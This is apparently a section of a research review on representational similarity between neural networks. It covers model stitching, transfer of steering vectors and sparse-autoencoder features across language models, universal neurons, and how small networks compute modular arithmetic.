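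Their invariance-aware stitching accounts for what the sender ignores. For each training image, they adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the image does. They train *T* on these artificial inputs, with the receiver's responses to them as targets, and then test the hybrid on normal images. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to the artificial input much as it would to the original image, and the map works. If the sender relies only on the coloured pixels, the receiver may respond to the artificial input as it would to noise, and *T* then learns the wrong correspondence.

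Under this test, the pixel network's agreement with the ordinary classifier quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell less for a self-supervised network, and least for a classifier trained from another seed. This suggests that self-supervised and supervised networks differ in ways that the original stitching experiments missed. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of similarity to check their method against.

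Almudévar and Ortega argue that stitching must succeed in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded information needed for the task. They prove that two representations contain the same information about a task only if each can replace the other without loss. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible map and later layers that make the best possible use of their input. They therefore score each pair by the lower of its two results. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks, many stitched much better in one direction than the other.

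The two-way condition might not separate the colour network from the digit network. If colour and digit always go together, both networks contain the information needed to name the class. Smith and colleagues found that stitching the digit network into the colour network also matched or beat the receiver's own accuracy at some layers. Naming both the colour and the digit when the two vary independently is a finer task that would separate the networks. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine task carries over to coarser tasks derived from it, but similarity on a coarse task need not carry over to finer ones. Sorting photographs into ten categories is a very coarse test of whether two networks share a concept.

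### Carrying features between language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words), so a map between two language models has to do much more than line up ten clusters. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family, using affine maps trained mainly by direct matching. When they fed activations from the larger of two GPT-2 models into the smaller, the smaller model's prediction loss rose from 3.07 to 3.35 (lower is better). When they fed activations from the smaller into the larger, the larger model's loss rose from 2.77 to 3.08, about the same as the smaller model's original loss. For a pair of Gemma 2 models, stitching from small to large gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

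The same maps can transfer features between networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Chen and colleagues transferred these dictionaries from smaller models to larger ones. The transferred dictionaries described the larger models less well than dictionaries trained on those models, but starting from them cut the computation needed to train a good dictionary by 30–50%.

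Features that tracked sentence structure transferred fairly consistently. Features that tracked meaning mostly transferred either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the features that a smaller model lacks could include the concepts needed to state a goal.

Researchers have also transferred steering vectors, which are directions they add to a model's activations to influence its output. Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors between the two Gemma models. Vectors that make a model reply in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to transfer better for common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred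 steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one, and between GPT-2 models. They fitted their linear map only on the vectors that the models use to score possible next tokens. In most cases, the transferred steering vectors had effects similar to the originals.

Models from one family usually share a design and much of their training data, so transfers between them are limited evidence about independent learners. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then used that rotation to transfer the directions for 300 other words.

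Murphy and Brostow judged the result by its side effects. Steering a model towards "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburettor". Across 56 ordered pairs of models, the side effects of the transferred directions correlated with those of the receiver's own directions at 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words failed. The cluster explanation doesn't easily account for this, because the 300 words weren't used to fit the map. But all the models are Transformers trained to predict human text, so their common design and similar data could still explain much of the match.

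Transferring a model's state for a whole question seems harder. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small networks to translate such states from one model to another. For three pairs of models that read text from left to right, the translated state was closest to the state for the correct question, out of 20 unseen questions, 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The result was exactly at chance with FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the words on both sides of each position.

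Even a good translation didn't always affect what the receiving model wrote. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted translated states from Qwen2 into Phi-3, the output reflected the right question in 23% of trials, compared with none when the state came from a different question. The two pairs with Mistral as the receiver showed no effect. Each pair had only 30 trials, based on ten questions, and the one positive result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). The experiment is weak evidence about which architectures are compatible, but it shows that a close match between activations doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use them.

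Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Steering directions transferred both ways in all 437 pairings with language models, but had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving network's own directions. About two-thirds of the increase for a target category also appeared in closely related categories, so much of what transferred was coarse. Self-supervised image networks, which have no built-in category outputs, matched language models less well on these directions than versions with randomised layers did. The transfer may therefore depend on both networks having outputs based on human words or categories. That would limit its support for step 3 of the argument, which concerns learners with no human data.

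## Finding the same neurons and features in different networks

Similarity scores and stitching mostly compare whole layers, but step 2 of the argument is about whether a particular variable, such as the amount of diamond, appears as a separate item in different networks. The most direct way to check is to match the parts of two networks one by one.

### Matching neurons

Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record every neuron's activation on each input. They correlate each neuron in network *A* with every neuron in network *B* and pair it with the *B* neuron that has the highest correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so two neurons that detect the same thing score close to 1 even if one has much larger activations. Researchers can match several neurons in *A* to the same neuron in *B*, or they can require one-to-one pairs and use an algorithm to find the set with the highest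 total correlation.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried both kinds of pairing on four image classifiers. The networks had the same design (a slightly modified AlexNet) and were trained on the same photographs, but started from different weights. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the first layer, the best-matched neurons of two networks had correlations near 1, and the worst-matched about 0.3. Some features recurred almost exactly, while others seemed to appear in only one network. Matches were closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth.

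Some matches became much worse when Li and colleagues required one-to-one pairs. They suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated neuron, even though both networks cover faces equally well. They also found that small groups of neurons in different networks spanned similar subspaces (a subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions), although the individual neurons in each group differed.

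Researchers studying image models also found recurring neurons by inspecting them. Besides curve detectors, Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and coarse texture on the other. This helps them find the boundary between an object and its background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. Going beyond such anecdotal evidence, Amil Dravid and colleagues searched systematically for "Rosetta neurons", units common to a whole collection of vision models. Their 2023 study is usually cited for the claim that many such neurons recur.

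Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons in language models. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed, to give universality its best chance, and correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens of text. A network with tens of thousands of neurons will always contain some fairly good match, so they needed a baseline. They repeated the search after replacing the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons:

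excess correlation of neuron *i* = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. About 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified (1,253 of 98,304), as did a similar share in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but a neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them.

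Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, negation, or topics such as places in Canada. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that more than 80% of them stay universal at later stages. Removing this small group of neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions.

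### Why a neuron is the wrong unit

One neuron can represent several features, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, and a network can spread one feature over many neurons. A share of 1–5% is therefore less discouraging than it would be if each neuron represented one feature.

Suppose network *A* has 100 neurons, each for a different feature, and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Network *B* encodes the same 100 features, but each of its neurons mixes all of them with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If the mixtures are also uncorrelated with one another, *B* is a rotation of *A*, and their CKA is 1. But no neuron in *A* has a correlation above 1/√100 = 0.1 with any neuron in *B*, so matching individual neurons would make the networks look unrelated.

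If a feature is present in every model but never confined to a single neuron, the random mixtures in Gurnee and colleagues' baseline may match it about as well as neurons do, and the excess correlation will be near zero. So their low percentages are evidence that networks rarely give a feature its own neuron in the same way, but they are weak evidence about whether the networks learn the same features. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons aren't the right unit for studying most of what a network does.

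### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in any direction of activation space. It is based on the idea that a network can represent far more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present in any one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The network should represent the headline as a sum of directions for tennis, each player, England, a decisive victory and so on, with nothing for unrelated concepts such as algebraic geometry.

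The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁*h* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is a direction in activation space, and each entry of *z* measures how strongly the matching direction is present. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. In a typical case, *h* has 768 numbers, the dictionary has 16,384 directions, and *k* is 64. Older versions penalize the total size of the entries in *z* instead of fixing *k*.

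The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means. They usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate the feature, then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, showed that many of the features autoencoders find in language models are easy for people to interpret.

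Two dictionaries trained on the same network have directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them by the cosine of the angle between directions. Most count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, or an angle of about 45 degrees or less. A match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance, because in 768 dimensions even the closest of 16,384 random directions would rarely reach a cosine of 0.2. Dictionaries from different networks have no common space, so researchers have to correlate their features' activations on the same texts, as they do with neurons.

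### One network, two dictionaries

Training an autoencoder twice on the same network can produce different dictionaries of features, which suggests that autoencoders don't simply read off the features the network uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. They paired the features one-to-one and counted a feature as shared only if its input weights and its output direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,072 features, 30% were shared.

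Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another run had a quite different meaning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

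This experiment used only one language model, so differences between networks can't explain any of the disagreement. If someone trains an autoencoder on each of two networks and finds that 30% of features match, they can't infer that the other 70% are unique to one network, because two autoencoders trained on the same network might match no better.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

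The unstable features had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned fragments of words over three times as often. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. A count of matching features therefore understates how much of the network's activity the dictionaries represent in the same way.

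The unstable features were also concentrated in a part of activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and they spanned roughly the same subspace in different runs. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern among neurons a decade earlier.

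Some concepts may not divide naturally into separate directions. The time of year, for example, would fit naturally on a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match, although both sets describe the same circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points on a circle and found that they kept reducing their training loss by adding more directions around it, up to several dozen. The autoencoders mostly stopped doing this on circles and spheres whose points also varied in distance from the centre. The study didn't test different seeds. It is unclear how common such features are in real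 networks.

### Which features come back

The share of features that recur depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70M for each of three values of *k*. About 64% of features were stable across all three runs with *k* = 64, and about 56% with *k* = 128. With *k* = 256, 3% were stable, partly because most of the dictionary had almost stopped activating.

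The amount of training data also affects how many features two autoencoders share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a TopK-style autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version, but shared only 2% of its features by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations accurately long before its features stabilize, so a low match between two networks may only mean that the autoencoders needed more data.

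Lim and colleagues also asked whether a single run could predict which of its features would recur. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, with crowded features more likely to recur. They had expected isolated features to be more reliable, since a crowded region would seem to leave more freedom. A crowded feature has more near misses to match with, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. How often a feature was active was a weak predictor on its own.

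Peng and colleagues propose a theory of why some features are stable. They assume that a network's representation of an input *x* is exactly *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), where the columns of *A* are *M* sufficiently distinct directions and *z*(*x*) has at most *K* non-zero entries, which they call atomic features. If the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of *K* atomic features, this description is almost unique. No comparable dictionary of directions can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active features per input, and one with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* active features for some input.

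Their intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save a word by naming the pair. Once the two can occur apart, separate words are more economical, because describing a tree on its own would otherwise take the word for the pair and another word meaning "without the pavement".

Peng and colleagues then prove that a dictionary with only *m* entries, too few for all the atoms, still recovers the most common ones, given a suitable *k*. If *pᵢ* is the share of inputs that contain atom *i*, the guarantee covers every atom with

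*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *T*(*m*) is the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. This is a weak guarantee. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², it covers only on the order of √*m* atoms. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more.

The theory predicts that common features survive changes in dictionary size and training text. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%, so similarity between the texts can't fully explain the dictionaries' overlap.

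They also propose an explanation for why some features seem to disappear. A small dictionary had one feature for words beginning with "a". A medium-sized one replaced it with features for "ab", "ap", "as" and so on, and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones. They argue that each direction in the medium-sized dictionary mixed the general feature with a specific one. The general feature did not disappear when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features (a larger *k*), so a badly chosen *k* may explain much of this splitting.

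These results are encouraging for step 2, because stable atoms would be the separate variables that the argument needs. But the theory starts by assuming that atoms exist, and its tests don't rule out other explanations. It is also in some tension with the finding about crowding. If closely packed directions are often mixtures that share an atom, as Peng and colleagues suggest, then some of the features that Lim and colleagues found most stable may also be mixtures, so a feature that recurs in every run isn't necessarily basic.

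| Source | Network | What differed between autoencoders | Share of features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | 52% (in at least 95% of runs) |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Seed | 64%, 56% or 3%, depending on *k* |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Amount of data (50 or 500 million tokens) | 29% |
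| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training text | 26–59% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Dictionary size | About 70% (in every larger dictionary) |

All these figures use a cosine threshold of 0.7, but the studies pair features in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Matching features across networks

In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues made an early attempt to match autoencoder features across language models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan's team found that the features spanned similar spaces in different models. Matching individual features was less successful. Pairing features after training generally finds partners for only a minority of them.

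Peng and colleagues got a similar result with their two embedding models. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, and about 11,000 of them (8%) had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 (21%) did. Some of the shared features were quite specific, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and a genus of plants called milkvetches. When they trained smaller dictionaries on the same model but different texts, 22–61% of features matched at the 0.7 threshold. The gap suggests that the models do differ somewhat, although the smaller dictionaries were an eighth the size, and larger ones tend to overlap less.

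Another approach trains one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several networks at once, so no matching is needed. A crosscoder has a separate set of directions for each network but a single list *z* of active features. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between networks, such as a model and a later version of it, by looking for features that only one of them uses.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed the shared dictionary of features in *SharedSAE* to describe each model well on its own. They used four language models of about a billion parameters from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers first cut the text into stretches that end at the same point for all four. Each model has its own input and output weights, but each dictionary entry is meant to represent the same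 feature in every model. Training rewards the system for rebuilding each model's activations both from its own list of active features and from the other models' lists. Half of the time, the active features are selected using only one model, chosen at random, so that the dictionary later works with any single model.

The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83% when each model had its own autoencoder. For a typical token, the four models independently picked 59 of the same features out of 128. The correlations between a feature's activations in different models were also 1.8 times as high as when separately trained autoencoders' features were matched afterwards.

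The models could agree because training forced them to, since each has its own adjustable weights and the training objective directly rewards agreement. To partly address this, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached models that had played no part in making it, training only the new model's weights. These included a Qwen model with a partly different architecture and a model from another company, Tencent. In each case, the shared dictionary did at least 97% as well as an autoencoder made for that model. One vocabulary can therefore describe several language models with little loss, though each model might not have arrived at that vocabulary by itself. Some agreement is also inevitable because all the models are processing the same words.

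Networks can also share a feature but use it somewhat differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each shared feature responds to its concept in the input and how strongly it affects the output. Across pairs of models, the correlations for these scores were only 0.52 and 0.48. Networks trained on arithmetic have also sometimes learned quite different circuits for the same task.

### Are researchers only counting the clean features?

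The published examples of shared features tend to be easy to recognise, like curves, letters of the alphabet or mechanical bearings. If researchers notice and report mainly the features that make sense to them, shared human concepts will seem more common than they are. This bias may affect Olah and colleagues' evidence, because they started from neurons they could interpret. Gurnee and colleagues avoided it when matching neurons, because they chose neurons by correlation and interpreted them afterwards. But their result covers only a few per cent of neurons and doesn't show what the rest of the network represents.

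Autoencoders don't remove the problem, because a feature can have a convincing description without reflecting anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, presumably because even random activations depend on the words in the text. But hardly any of them were stable across seeds, whereas many features in the trained GPT-2 were. Recurrence is therefore a better sign that a feature reflects something the network has learned than a good description is.

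It is also hard to say how many features are recognisable. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether the tokens a feature promotes are close in spelling and meaning, and whether its effect is concentrated on a few of them. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The figure depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature for medical texts might fail simply because medical terms aren't spelled alike. Still, some of the features that failed may have no meaning that can be stated in a phrase, and could instead help direct the model's attention from one part of a text to another.

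The same caution applies to the shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature a single automatic description for all four models, and only 11% of these descriptions were clear enough to pass their test, although separate autoencoders did no better. They also searched for features matching 13 kinds of concept from earlier research. Most candidates failed because they tracked a related topic instead of the concept itself. Those that passed included features for positive and negative evaluation, one of which worked in two languages.

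Recognisable features are more likely to recur, though Paulo and Belrose's orphans show that not all of them do. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect description score. Choosing clean examples therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent similarity between networks, but not all of it.

For a goal such as maximising diamond, whether the concept of diamond recurs matters more than the average share of features that do. A dictionary in which half the features are stable may still lack that concept. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, a feature must be common enough in both sets of training data for us to expect it in both dictionaries. Language models trained on similar text easily meet that condition for thousands of concepts. A learner with no human data would meet it for diamond only if diamonds, or things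 that depend on them, made up enough of what it had to predict.

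## Networks that behave alike but compute differently

Partial matches between dictionaries are hard to interpret because nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model. Small networks trained on arithmetic largely avoid this problem, because researchers can test them on every possible question and work out most of their computation from their weights. Researchers can then check whether networks that give identical answers compute them the same way.

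### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo *p* gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*, so it wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer added modulo 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and describe it in three steps.

1. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*f*/*p*. The whole number *f* is the frequency. Counting from 0 up to *p* goes round the circle *f* times.
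2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into a point at the sum of their angles, using rules such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). If *p* is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

Suppose *p* is 7 and the network adds 5 and 4, so the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 lies at 257 degrees and 4 at 206 degrees. The total is 463 degrees, or 103 after taking off a full turn, which is the position of 2. The candidates get these scores:

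| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because numbers that are close together on one circle are further apart on the other. Modulo 59, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.006, so networks usually use several; Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed the same pattern.

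Networks that differ only in their random seed often learn different frequencies, so different numbers lie close together in each. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, trained modulo 59, used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. On the circle for frequency 3, the neighbours of 0 are 20 and 39, because 3 × 20 is one more than 59. On the circle for frequency 17, they are 7 and 52.

A network that uses only frequency 3 and another that uses only frequency 17 can both get every sum right, but their mutual nearest-neighbour score, counting two neighbours each, is 0. Their CKA is also 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers. If each network instead had five circles of equal size, two of them at shared frequencies, their CKA would be 0.4. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant, modulo 59, turns the frequency-3 circle into the frequency-17 circle, so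 the networks share a structure. Similarity scores don't detect it because they compare how the two networks represent the same number.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that don't seem to add the angles. These networks average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

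All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find the line, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains a piece of topping. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, whereas the clock needs multiplication. The pizza's score for a candidate is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

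The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when *a* and *b* lie almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

The procedure a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues fixed the pizza network's attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different positions, at equal weights. As they restored normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only when attention was closer to normal.

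Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles, and at most 12% of deeper ones did. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict, so some networks that failed may have had imperfect circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

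In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. They grouped neurons by frequency and compared hundreds of networks. In the layer after attention, both designs arranged the inputs in the same disc, formed by adding the two points. This was true even of the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, a doughnut-like surface, and the disc is a projection of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, doesn't arise naturally. Despite the shared shape in this layer, Zhong and colleagues' example networks weren't identical, since the final scores depended much more on the distance between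 *a* and *b* in the pizza network than in the clock network.

McCracken and colleagues propose a broader description that covers all these networks. They compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the overlap between the groups identifies the answer. The description fits networks with and without attention, but it doesn't specify the frequencies or the details of the computation, so calling the networks instances of one algorithm means ignoring their differences in both.

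### Shared families and individual solutions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, examined the same issue using a wider class of tasks, in which a network combines two operations from a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to identify the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Modular addition is a simpler case, in which the operations are rotations.

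Chughtai and colleagues' account is that the network represents each operation as a matrix ρ, so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). It multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate by

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, it equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock's score. Every finite group has a limited stock of basic sets of matrices to draw on, just as modular addition has a limited stock of frequencies.

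This account fit networks of two designs trained on seven groups. But Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, changing only the random seed, and the networks didn't all use the same sets of matrices. Most networks used two sets. The most common sets were one of 4 × 4 matrices and one of single numbers that record whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Simpler sets appeared more often, but not reliably enough to predict which sets a particular network would learn.

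Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for weak universality, where networks draw their solutions from a common family, but against strong universality, where they also learn the same features and circuits. A periodic table of features could therefore exist even if each network used only some of the features in it.

Even the shared family is open to dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks of the same design on reorderings of five and six objects and explained them differently. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct values from each input. Each value corresponded to a coset, a block of reorderings with something in common, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. Five objects give 25 blocks of this kind, and knowing which of them contain a reordering is enough to identify it. A network can therefore find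 the answer by ruling out blocks, without multiplying matrices.

The two accounts overlap mathematically, which helps explain how both could fit. A 5 × 5 table with a 1 marking where each object lands fully describes a reordering, and the 4 × 4 matrices carry the same information in compressed form. Neurons that track positions will therefore also look like parts of a matrix. Stander and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple. The claim that two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how researchers describe what the networks do.

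### The same picture from different networks

The arithmetic networks seem to share some structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found much less in common between networks that draw the same picture. Each of these tiny networks takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces one image. Researchers can also display each neuron's activations as an image, which shows what the neuron does on every input.

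Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. One line of pictures led to a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew the skull into ordinary layers. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard training method, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

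In the Picbreeder network, the skull's symmetry appeared in early layers, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the hidden neurons showed irregular patchworks, the symmetry appeared only in the final output, and similar weight changes distorted the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled because properties that should vary independently change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They found the same contrast when they looked at principal components and at random changes to many weights at once, so it is unlikely that the trained network had the same features in different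 directions.

The comparison favours the Picbreeder network, because the skull was its own output and visitors had selected its ancestors partly for their pleasing variations. The networks are also very small, and each fits only one image, although Kumar and colleagues report similar results for two other pictures. They have much less evidence about language models. In one example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. The skulls show that networks with identical output can differ internally, but not how common such differences are in large networks.

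Gradient descent doesn't always lead to fractured internals. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the picture network's activations and rewarded the picture network for making them easy to compress. The picture network still drew its target, a butterfly, almost perfectly, and its internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

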